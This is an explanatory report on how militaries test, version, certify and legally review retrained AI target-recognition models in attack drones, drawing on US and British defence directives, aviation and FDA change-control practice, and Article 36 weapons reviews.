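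The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors the system during use and intervenes if it exceeds set limits. Such a monitor could keep a drone inside a permitted area whichever model the drone carried, but it couldn't determine whether a vehicle in that area was a tractor.

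*JSP 936 Part 1*, which the Ministry of Defence describes as its principal policy framework for AI, also covers changes that don't alter a model's weights. After a substantive change to a processor or operating system, the project must show that performance is still satisfactory. Users must take part in testing after retraining, which could help reveal the mismatch between an operator's habits and a new model's errors. Projects can depart from some requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The second part of the directive is not publicly available, according to a military ethics site's page on *JSP 936*.

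Neither the American manual nor the British directive prescribes a number of trials for a retrained recogniser. Under the manual, test agencies define what counts as adequate, while the directive calls for confidence that matches the risk of failure. A project needs about 300 trials without a failure if the tolerable failure rate is one in 100, and about 30,000 if it is one in 10,000, so most of the difficulty is in choosing that rate.

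### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The office that issued the American manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote in his memo that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

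The Government Accountability Office reported on the order's effects in June 2026, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the findings. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

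Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, often in fields they didn't know well. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops, a finding about risk rather than a confirmed case. The armed services still have their own test teams, but the independent check on their work has shrunk. That check includes the power to approve exceptions to the manual, which the office holds only for programmes on its oversight list.

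Outsiders can also see fewer of the test results. On 30 July 2026, the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online. They often described how well weapons worked, so their removal makes it harder for outside researchers to tell whether an update caused problems.

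A separate Pentagon office oversees the responsible use of AI. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Whether full retesting takes too long

Hegseth has defended faster procurement by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That argument also has some force for retrained models. If the US Navy can install a new model every six days, testers would have to complete 500 live trials a day to reach 3,000 before the next version arrived. Repeating every live trial for each version would leave the force permanently behind on updates.

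Test reports don't show how many more targets are missed when a delay keeps the old model in use. Suppose a fifth of enemy tanks now carry tyres. The old model finds 90 per cent of ordinary tanks and 30 per cent of those with tyres, or 78 per cent overall. The new one finds 88 and 80 per cent, or 86.4 per cent overall. If drones encounter 100 tanks a day, a 60-day delay means they miss about 500 more tanks than they would with the new model. The old model's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its 3,000 trials took place before the enemy started using tyres.

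But this calculation leaves out the people a new error could kill. Suppose the new model mistakes one more tractor in every 1,000 for a tank, and the drones pass 2,000 tractors a day. That adds two false detections a day, yet a test with 1,000 tractors would have a 37 per cent chance of showing none of these new errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Most such detections will probably cause no harm if a pilot chooses every target, but each could lead to an attack on a farmer if the drone attacks on its own. An army therefore has good reason to accept a lightly tested model for drones with pilots and refuse it for autonomous ones.

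Much of the delay is also avoidable, since testers can test a model on stored images and in simulations within hours and save live flights for what can't be tested any other way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that continuous delivery of AI updates requires testing that keeps pace, and warns the Air Force against staying "frozen in place" in its test methods. This supports adding test staff and equipment, which takes time and money.

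An army that can't wait could install the new model only where tanks with tyres have appeared, and require a pilot to confirm every target. The fleet would then carry mixed versions, with the problems described earlier. But if the drones encountered 300 civilian vehicles a day and the pilots recorded the model's output for each, the army would have 3,000 trials in ten days, provided nobody retrained the model in the meantime.

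## What counts as a version, and how versions are certified and controlled

Those 3,000 trials are evidence about a single model only if the army can show that every drone carried that model for all ten days. Weapons programmes already track what is inside each weapon through configuration control, which engineers developed for parts such as engines, circuit boards and hand-written code. The same procedure can be used for a file of trained weights, but some of the usual shortcuts don't work for weights.

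### How weapons programmes control changes

The US Department of Defense's handbook on the subject is *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), also called MIL-HDBK-61B. The most recent edition, MIL-HDBK-61B(1), is guidance and cannot be cited as a requirement, so a manufacturer has to follow it only as far as its contract demands. *Change Control*, a procedure written for a programme office, cites both the handbook and the industry standard EIA-649C.

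The procedure starts from baselines, which are approved descriptions of the weapon that can be changed only through a formal process. For a drone, the functional baseline might require it to detect a tank at 500 metres. The allocated baseline would divide that requirement among the parts, for instance by giving the recogniser 50 milliseconds to process each frame. The product baseline would contain the drawings, parts lists and software files the factory uses to build the drone.

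Anyone who wants to alter a baseline submits a change request. According to slides by Systems and Proposal Engineering Company (2024), the request identifies the proposed change and establishes its impact. Engineers, testers and supply staff typically assess how the change would affect safety, performance, cost, spare parts and training. A board or the programme manager then approves or rejects the change. An older edition of the handbook, DoD's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), explains that assessing the impact before deciding avoids surprises later.

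In the last step, auditors compare test results with the requirements, and the finished weapon with its documents. DoD's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2002), a draft of the current handbook, says programmes should verify and record changes throughout a product's life. In a similar British policy, JSP 945, the Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2021) describes configuration management as critical to safety, functionality, supportability and cost.

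### Small changes with large effects

American programmes usually sort changes by their expected effect. Changes that affect performance, safety or the fit with other parts are major, and others, such as a corrected drawing, are minor. Engineers have to predict the effect before testing, which they do by tracing connections from the part that changes. If a bracket becomes 2 millimetres thicker, they check its weight, the clearance around it and the screws that hold it, but they don't retest the radio. In practice, the extent of the change guides how much they assess and retest.

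The Patriot failure showed that this can go wrong even with hand-written code. With trained models, it goes wrong in both directions. The first row of the table comes from experiments by Summers and Dinneen, and the other rows from Rane's.

| Change request | What the request would list | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Train again with a new seed | One number in the recipe | About 10.7% changed |
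| Convert again with other calibration images | 256 pictures | 3.44% changed |
| Convert with different software, in strict 32-bit arithmetic | A new program | None changed in 34 conversions |

A board that judged by the middle column might approve the first two requests in a minute and spend its afternoon on the third.

A programme can fix this by measuring a change before classifying it. The developers run the old and new models on a fixed set of images, including critical subsets such as farm vehicles, and attach the disagreement rate and the negative flips to the change request. This takes little computing, but the new model has to exist before the board can classify the request. For hardware, a board normally decides from a drawing before anybody makes the part.

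### What a version record contains

Suppose a manufacturer calls the software on its drones "release 7". Nobody could tell from that name which calibration images the engineers used, or whether the cut-off was 0.60 or 0.50. A version record would list everything needed to identify the installed system and find out how the developers made it. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example of an entry |
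|---|---|
| Installed weights | Hash of the converted 8-bit file |
| Original weights | Hash of the 32-bit file from the training run |
| Training data | Revision 14, 112,000 images, with a hash of the collection |
| Labels | Revision 9, in which armed pickups count as military |
| Code | Exact revisions of the training and onboard programs and their libraries |
| Random seed | 42, on four processors |
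| Conversion | Converter version, 8-bit, hash of the 256 calibration images |
| Chip | Model, driver and compiler version |
| Sensor | Camera, lens and the limits for rescaling brightness |
| Thresholds | Cut-off 0.60, three frames in a row |
| Test results | Test set revision, scores for each subset, disagreement with release 6 |

The installed weights, onboard code, chip, sensor and thresholds determine what the drone does, so changing any of them creates a new version. The seed, training data and labels were used to produce the weights. Revising the labels does not affect a drone already in service, but an engineer investigating why release 7 attacks pickups carrying ladders would check the label revision early.

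### What a hash proves

The record identifies files by their cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common public hash formula, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and nobody has publicly shown how to make such a pair on purpose.

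The manufacturer can hash each file, put the hashes into the record along with the settings, and then hash the whole record. With H for the formula:

version hash = H( H(weights), H(onboard code), H(conversion settings), cut-off, … )

If anyone swaps the weights or lowers the cut-off, the version hash changes. A technician can recalculate it on the drone within seconds and compare it with the approved one. The method is weaker for hardware such as a lens, which can't be hashed. The record can hold only the lens's part number, and a person has to check that the lens on the drone matches it.

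A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. A model that mistakes tractors for tanks can still have a matching hash. The hash changes completely if an engineer saves the same weights with a new date in the file, even though every answer stays the same. It also changes completely if the developers retrain the model with another seed, which may change a tenth of the answers. Similar hashes don't indicate similar models.

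### Certifying a model, a recipe or an envelope

A manufacturer that retrains often would like its certificate to cover more than one file. The authority could certify the exact model, the training recipe, or a performance envelope, which is a set of limits within which the manufacturer may replace models. The costs of these options differ a great deal, for example when a manufacturer updates its recogniser ten times a year for drones with three kinds of chip.

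If the authority certifies the exact model, it approves one version, identified by its hash, and the test results apply to the model the drone carries. But the manufacturer then needs 30 certificates a year, each with its own tests. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, argues that a system can't keep pace with weekly updates if every patch requires certification from scratch. While a force waits for a new certificate, it keeps flying the approved model, which misses tanks with tyres on them.

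If the authority certifies the recipe, it accepts any model that the approved data, code and settings produce. Once the manufacturer has produced the 59 good models in a row that show at most 5 per cent of runs are bad, further models from the same recipe take almost no extra work to approve. But each revision of the data restarts the count, so ten updates a year would require at least 590 training runs. The certificate also permits some bad models. If 5 per cent of runs are bad and nobody tests the individual models, the chance that at least one installed model is bad exceeds one half after 14 models (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The authority could remove that risk by requiring the manufacturer to repeat one approved run exactly, but this would only reproduce the old model, and only on matching hardware and software.

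A performance envelope might require a model to detect at least 90 per cent of tanks in each kind of weather and mistake at most one tractor in 500 for a tank, under stated operating conditions. Any model that passes the tests may replace the current one. The authority does the expensive work once, when it chooses the limits and collects the test images, although it has to keep adding images as the old ones become less useful. The manufacturer then tests its 30 converted models a year against fixed limits. This approach controls behaviour directly, but only the behaviour that the tests measure. If the tests contain no silage heaps, two models can both pass and still classify the heaps differently.

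Small permitted changes can also add up. Let f₀ be the first approved model and f₁, f₂ and so on its replacements. If the tenth replacement answers differently from f₀ on some image, the answer must have changed at one or more of the ten updates. So for k updates,

D(f₀, fₖ) ≤ D(f₀, f₁) + D(f₁, f₂) + … + D(fₖ₋₁, fₖ)

where D is the disagreement rate. If the envelope lets each model disagree with its predecessor on 2 per cent of inputs, the tenth replacement may disagree with the first model on up to 20 per cent, although no single update broke the rule. Errors on tractors can creep up in the same way if testers compare each model only with the previous one. Comparing every model with f₀ would block real improvements, so it makes more sense to set fixed limits on errors.

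The best arrangement is probably to use the envelope to determine which candidates qualify, then have the authority certify the version hash of each one that passes. The army still has to test every model, but it doesn't have to argue about the standard each time.

### Frozen models in aviation

European work on certifying machine learning in aircraft has focused on models that developers train before approval and then freeze. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, ran a research project on whether the data represent the conditions of use, how well a model's performance carries over to new inputs, and how robust the model and its training algorithm are.

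The project proposed a way to apply EASA's W-shaped development process. In the first half of the W, developers move from requirements to data and training, then check the trained model. In the second half, they convert the model for the aircraft's computer and check the converted version to catch failures such as a rounding error that pushes an object below the cut-off.

The standard that would make this routine is unfinished. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, are drafting it as ARP6983 and ED-324 through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still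 listed ED-324 as under development. The working group's page at EUROCAE gives a date of 31 December 2026, so the standard was apparently still a draft in October.

The draft's title calls it a "process standard", which suggests that approval will depend on how the developers worked as well as on the finished model. That would be close to certifying the recipe and the exact model together. A weapons programme could adopt most of this, especially the separate check after conversion. But civil aviation data that represent the conditions of use this year will mostly still do so next year, because nobody alters runways to defeat a recogniser, as an adversary might alter targets.

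### Approved plans for change in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device request approval for future changes when it requests approval for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to do this for software that uses AI. The agency lists the August 2025 text as final. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other changes still need a new application.

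Suppose a company sells a program that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and its plan allows retraining on images from new cameras. The method specifies how specialists label the images and requires the new model to detect at least 90 per cent of cases on every camera, old or new. The impact assessment covers the risk that retraining on images from a new camera makes the model worse on the old ones. If a retrained model detects 93 per cent of cases on the new camera but only 88 per cent on an old one, the company may not install it under the plan.

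Such a plan combines a restricted recipe with a performance envelope. A drone maker could write a similar plan that allows added pictures of existing vehicle classes, rules out new classes and new cut-offs, and sets separate error limits for tractors, buses and ambulances.

### Whether civil rules suit an enemy who adapts

A medical manufacturer can list most of the changes it will need, because it decides which cameras to support. Diseases and patients also change, but not to get around the plan. An army can't list next year's camouflage, because the enemy chooses it and may choose something the plan doesn't cover. If the plan covers tanks under nets and the enemy uses tyres instead, the army can't make the update it needs under that plan.

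The army could write a broader plan that allows retraining on pictures of tanks under "any new covering". That would include tyres, but also a disguise that makes a tank look like a lorry loaded with hay. A model retrained to see through that disguise could start attacking hay lorries. A regulator can judge the risk of a planned change only if the plan describes it in some detail, and an army fighting an inventive enemy can't supply that detail.

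The army also has to keep the envelope's limits and test images secret, because an opponent who learns that the envelope includes no tests of vehicles under wet snow has a good reason to wait for wet snow. As a result, fewer outsiders can point out what is missing.

The civil approach does suit changes that the army makes for its own reasons, such as a new chip, camera or converter. The programme knows in advance what will change and can strictly limit how many of the software's answers may change as a result. For updates that respond to the enemy, a plan could fix the network, the training settings, the conversion and the error limits for civilian objects, so that only the added pictures vary. Before each test, an independent team would add images of the enemy's new trick and of harmless things that resemble it.

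Better records can reduce the remaining delay. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends the Evidential Tool Bus, a civilian framework that produces a timestamped assurance record after each patch, so that the authority can follow what changed and why. The paper rates the framework's technology readiness at 5 to 6 out of 9, which means it has not yet been proven in operational use. The framework would speed up the paperwork, but a retrained model would still need to go through trials.

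### What the British directive requires

MOD's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all defence projects that use AI, including weapons. It lists "AI in kinetic effects", meaning AI used to apply physical force, among the uses that merit special attention. The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, while the individual services and other large parts of the organisation handle moderate and minor ones.

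The directive draws on every kind of certification described above without using those names. When a network learns a behaviour that engineers can't break down into detailed software requirements, the project must assess the recipe by showing that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intended purpose. The project must also test the model across its intended operating conditions and define those in which it has performed acceptably, which amounts to part of an envelope. If engineers move the AI to a weapon with a different computer or different inputs, they must analyse and mitigate the differences.

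The directive sets strict version-control rules for data. Projects must record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes them in. They must keep all data that influence the AI's output, including metadata, under configuration control commensurate with the AI's own, so a revised set of labels would presumably count as a controlled change. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, its known errors and the conditions it was intended for. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the force must take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level.

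The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and other provisions are only recommendations. For example, contracts "should" consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. A project without that access can identify its model by a hash, but it can't retrain the model or check the labels for the cause of an error.

JSP 936 does not define a version or require a hash. Its cover note describes much of the document as an "aiming point", because many supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. The directive provides for a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers following ministry guidance document each model in a model card and the system around it in a system card. The version record would fit well in the system card, since a model card alone could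 leave out the lens and the cut-off.

### What the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction requires

The Pentagon's newest software rules, set out in *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the rules on 31 August, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

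The instruction is broad enough to include weapons, although it does not name them. It applies to all software throughout its life, including software embedded in equipment, and exempts research and prototypes only until they move into acquisition or operational use. It also makes the software acquisition pathway, a set of rules for buying in frequent small releases, the preferred way to buy software. DoD's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) list weapon systems among the programmes that already use this pathway. The instruction's references include neither Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, nor the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, so programme managers have to know about both from elsewhere.

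For ordinary code, the instruction requires much of what a version record needs. Programmes must build software through an automated process that generates a verifiable history of its origin and a cryptographic chain of custody. They must also keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components.

The instruction is less clear about whether trained weights count as software. It defines software mainly as programs made of instructions, together with recorded material that would allow someone to produce the program. Weights might count as such material, but the text does not mention them. One clause requires "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The clause appears in a passage on AI in software development, so the most natural reading is that it covers a coding assistant that wrote part of the tracker. It doesn't clearly cover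 the recogniser on the drone. The same clause gives "traceability of AI-driven components" as a purpose, which supports a wider reading, but the instruction would have settled the question only if it had required a hash of every installed model or something similarly explicit.

The department must also define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them in operation. These benchmarks form a simple performance envelope, and each programme sets the actual limits. Elsewhere the instruction favours speed, treating software as "never done" and testing as a continuous activity instead of a final gate, and delegating decisions to the lowest practical level. A programme can update a recogniser quickly under these rules, but it still needs a named person to approve an exact version at a definite point. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards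 which of several nearly finished models was approved.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the software acquisition pathway on an imagined AI targeting system. It found that the pathway's rules, read together with separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, explicitly support judging acceptable performance and deciding what evidence a release needs. But it also found that the core testing guidance does not fully include the AI-specific material. The September instruction, issued three months later, doesn't seem to close that gap, since it refers testers to the general software and cyber manuals.

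### Establishing which model was aboard

After a drone attacks the wrong target, investigators have to find out which software version it carried before they can explain why it attacked that target. If the drone's storage survives, they can hash the files and compare the hashes with those of approved versions. They can't do this for the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia unless somebody recovered its storage, because hashes from the wreckage of other drones can't establish which version it carried.

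An attack drone usually destroys its storage when it strikes, so an army that investigates its own weapons needs records kept elsewhere. A list of release dates is not enough, because a drone can miss an update. Suppose the army releases a new model on 1 June, but drone 417 is out of contact from 30 May to 9 June. If it attacks a farm on 8 June, it is running the old model, although the list shows the new one as current. The drone should therefore calculate its version hash at every start, sign it with a key stored in its chip, and send it to the ground station before launch. The ground station would keep the hash with the drone's serial number, the time, the permitted area and the kind of target.

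Without such a record, investigators can only estimate. Suppose 70 per cent of the fleet carried the new model on the day a drone hit a silage heap. In tests on similar heaps, the new model sees a tank 6 per cent of the time and the old one 1 per cent. The probability that this drone carried the new model is

0.7 × 0.06 / (0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.01) ≈ 93 per cent

Investigators can use this to decide which model to examine first. It would be poor evidence in a trial, partly because it relies on the assumption that drones with either model were equally likely to fly over silage.

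To explain a decision, investigators need the model's input as well as its exact version. They need the images as the model received them, after cropping and rescaling, along with the scores and the tracker's record. They can then run the archived model on the same frames. A drone could transmit its last few frames and highest scores just before it attacks, but jamming may block the transmission, and transmitting could reveal the drone's position. Armies will therefore often have to choose between making a drone harder to detect and being able to explain its mistakes.

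The archive has to contain the converted file, because training or converting again may produce a different model. A recogniser with 3 million 8-bit weights takes up about 3 megabytes, so a thousand versions would fit on a cheap memory stick. Keeping a few of the original onboard computers is harder, but investigators may need them if a score was close to the cut-off.

Outsiders also need a reason to believe that nobody replaced the archived file after the incident. The army could deposit a version's hash with a court or a parliamentary office on the day it installs that version. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. If the army later produces a record and files that match the hash, they must be the ones that existed on that day, and the drone's signed message before launch connects them to the flight. Neither JSP 936 nor the September instruction specifically requires such a deposit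 or a log of the version aboard each weapon.

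## When an update needs new approval or a new legal review

A version record shows that a drone's software has changed, but not whether anyone has to approve the change. Engineers treat every retrained model as a new version, but a lawyer may still consider the drone the same weapon and the earlier legal opinion on it valid.

Approval by officials and legal review by lawyers are separate procedures, and an update can require either one without the other.

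### Article 36 and modified weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain, but the United States and Türkiye are not.

Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, the US Army officers who described the tyre scenario for the Lieber Institute, write that lawyers don't generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind even states that haven't joined the protocol. But states have also promised to respect the law of armed conflict and not to use unlawful weapons, and they can hardly keep that promise without examining their weapons. The United States reviewed weapons before the protocol existed and still does so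 as policy.

Article 36 doesn't mention modifications, but the 2006 guide to legal reviews from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes them, even for weapons that have already passed a review. At that time, modifying a weapon usually meant changing its hardware or hand-written code.

States publish little about their reviews, so it is hard to establish how they apply the article to software. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja studied the available practice for the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They found that states that conduct reviews generally treat them as one part of a longer decision about design and purchase. In their view, a legal finding that a weapon's expected use is unlawful should override all other advice, but officials may still reject a weapon on technical or ethical grounds even if lawyers find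 its expected use lawful.

### What makes retrained software "new"

A sensible test of whether an update makes a weapon new has to look at what the weapon does. If any difference in a file counted, a drone would need a review whenever an engineer saved the same weights with another date. An army could retrain a tank recogniser to attack buses without a legal review if only a new airframe or warhead counted.

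Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, proposes a functional approach, which Goussac and Liivoja summarise. Reviewers list an AI system's functions, identify which ones international law regulates, and assess whether the system can comply. Under this approach, retraining a target recogniser would matter because the law of war regulates the choice of targets, but retraining a model that predicts battery life rarely would. Goussac and Liivoja favour this approach over a long argument about the meaning of "new", which they think could make reviews less useful.

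The functional approach identifies the software that lawyers should care about, but it doesn't show which retrainings need a fresh opinion. One way to decide is to check whether the facts behind the old opinion still hold. Suppose lawyers cleared a drone to attack tanks without a pilot in farming country because tests had shown that it mistakes at most one tractor in 500 for a tank. (The law of war sets no permitted error rate, so the lawyers would have to justify that figure.) Those tests were on the old model, so the retrained one needs its own. If it gets through about 1,500 independent tractor trials without a mistake, the testers can make the same claim with about 95% confidence (by the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 / 1,500, or 1 in 500), and the evidence still supports the opinion. If the testers can't make that claim, the drone needs a new opinion, even if the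 developers changed only the random seed.

This test depends on lawyers writing down the facts they relied on. If they write only that the drone is "sufficiently accurate", a tester has no specific fact to check.

### Which American weapons need senior approval

The main American rules on approval are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The head of research must also approve it before development, and the head of acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

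Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need these approvals. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. A drone that flies at the car its pilot has locked onto is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find any tank in an area is autonomous. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a base, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

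An update can move a weapon from one category to the other. Suppose programmers add a mode in which the pilot's drone picks its own targets. The drone now needs senior approval, even if its weights haven't changed, because the directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying other weapons. Telling crews to leave the new mode off wouldn't avoid this, since the directive also covers weapons with both kinds of mode.

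### When an approved weapon needs approval again

A modified version of a weapon that already has senior approval needs new approval if at least one of five things "substantially" differs from the approved version. The examples in the table are invented.

| What may differ | An update that could change it |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | A different network design, or possibly new weights |
| Intended missions | Hunting vehicles behind the front instead of guarding a bridge |
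| Intended environments | Snow-covered farmland instead of desert |
| Intended targets | Armed pickups as well as tanks |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | Tyres on tanks instead of nets |

The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of what the officials approved.

The directive defines neither "substantially" nor "system algorithms". Its stated aim of reducing unintended engagements supports counting new weights as a change to the algorithm, because the weights determine what the drone identifies as a tank. A programme manager could argue that retraining leaves the algorithm unchanged, since the network still does the same multiplications and additions with different numbers. Even if new weights do count, the number altered doesn't determine whether the change is substantial.

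Whether an update needs new approval also depends heavily on how the officials worded the original one. A model retrained on tanks with tyres falls within an approval for attacks on "tanks, including disguised tanks", but probably not within one for attacks on tanks under nets. A manager who expects frequent retraining therefore has a good reason to ask for broad wording at the start, when nobody knows which disguises the enemy will use. However, broader wording leaves the officials knowing less about what they are approving.

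The armed service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether an update needs new approval or a new legal review, so the people who want the update also decide whether to raise the question. The service can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice.

An update that does need new approval must get it both before formal development and before fielding. Outside the largest programmes, formal development starts after a preliminary design review. Retraining an existing model has no obvious equivalent to that review, so it is hard to say when in a six-day cycle the first approval would be due.

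In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

### Retesting and rapid reprogramming

The retesting rule is broader than the approval rule because it applies to any change made after the first operational tests, not only substantial ones, and covers semi-autonomous weapons as well. Each change must go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features haven't got worse. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this testing, which is a weakness now that the office has lost so many of its staff.

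The rule's details fit hand-written software better than trained models. Testers must look for new "operating states", and each new or revised state gets its own additional tests. A drone's states might be searching, tracking and attacking. If an update changes which states can follow one another, such as by letting the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

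Retraining typically leaves the drone's states and the permitted moves between them unchanged, but it changes which pictures make the drone move from searching to tracking. A tester who compared only the lists of states would find no difference between a model that ignores silage heaps and one that attacks them. The general duty to test every change still applies, but the specific triggers for a larger test would not be met.

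The directive also requires tests of AI systems to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, tests must show that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive evidently treats retraining as routine, and it is hard to believe that three senior officials were meant to approve it each time.

The two demands are compatible if an update only restores the behaviour that the officials approved. They approved a drone that finds tanks, the enemy's tyres stopped it from finding them, and the new model finds them again. But retraining usually changes other behaviour too. In the earlier example of an update with 500 gains and 300 losses, the gains may well bring the drone closer to what the officials approved while the losses take it further away. An army that describes the update only by its purpose will overlook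 the losses.

### What has changed since June 2026

In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September. There seems to be no public report of a new directive as of late November, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Nobody outside the department can yet tell whether the clause on modified weapons will change.

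According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, an April revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the department does field more autonomous weapons, more of its software updates will need new senior approval, unless the Pentagon narrows that rule. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions that determine which weapons need senior approval.

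The department has already set faster approval rules for weapons that destroy or disable drones. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that requires approval authorities to treat delay as a risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They must also use documentation from other services that have already cleared the same component or configuration. When tests show a low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

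The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.

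For an interceptor with a trained recogniser, the effect of this rule depends on what counts as the same configuration. If the configuration includes a hash of the weights, a retrained model is a different configuration, and the ban on repeating a review doesn't apply. If the configuration is only a product name and release number, the retrained model may count as the same system until somebody shows that it creates a new risk, and without a new review there may be nobody looking for one. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports a corrected November version of what appears to be the same memo, so some of these provisions may have changed.

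### What American lawyers review

The threshold for legal review is lower than for senior approval. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the acquisition or modification of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with no mention of substantial differences. It refers to Directive 2311.01, the department's programme for complying with the law of war. McKee and Colclough say that this second directive requires a review of all new or modified weapons. Taken literally, that includes a drone whose developers have changed only the random seed.

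The Army's rule is narrower. Under Army Regulation 27-53, as McKee and Colclough explain, soldiers who modify a fielded weapon invalidate its legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. A model retrained to find disguised tanks has the same intended use as its predecessor. Its anticipated effects may have changed, depending on what else it now classifies as a tank, and the Army can learn that only by testing it.

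The reviewers ask three questions from the department's Law of War Manual: whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining a recogniser does not affect the first answer and will rarely affect the third. It could change the second only if the new model were so bad that nobody could direct the drone at a military target. A model that mistakes one more tractor in 1,000 for a tank would still pass the review on all three questions.

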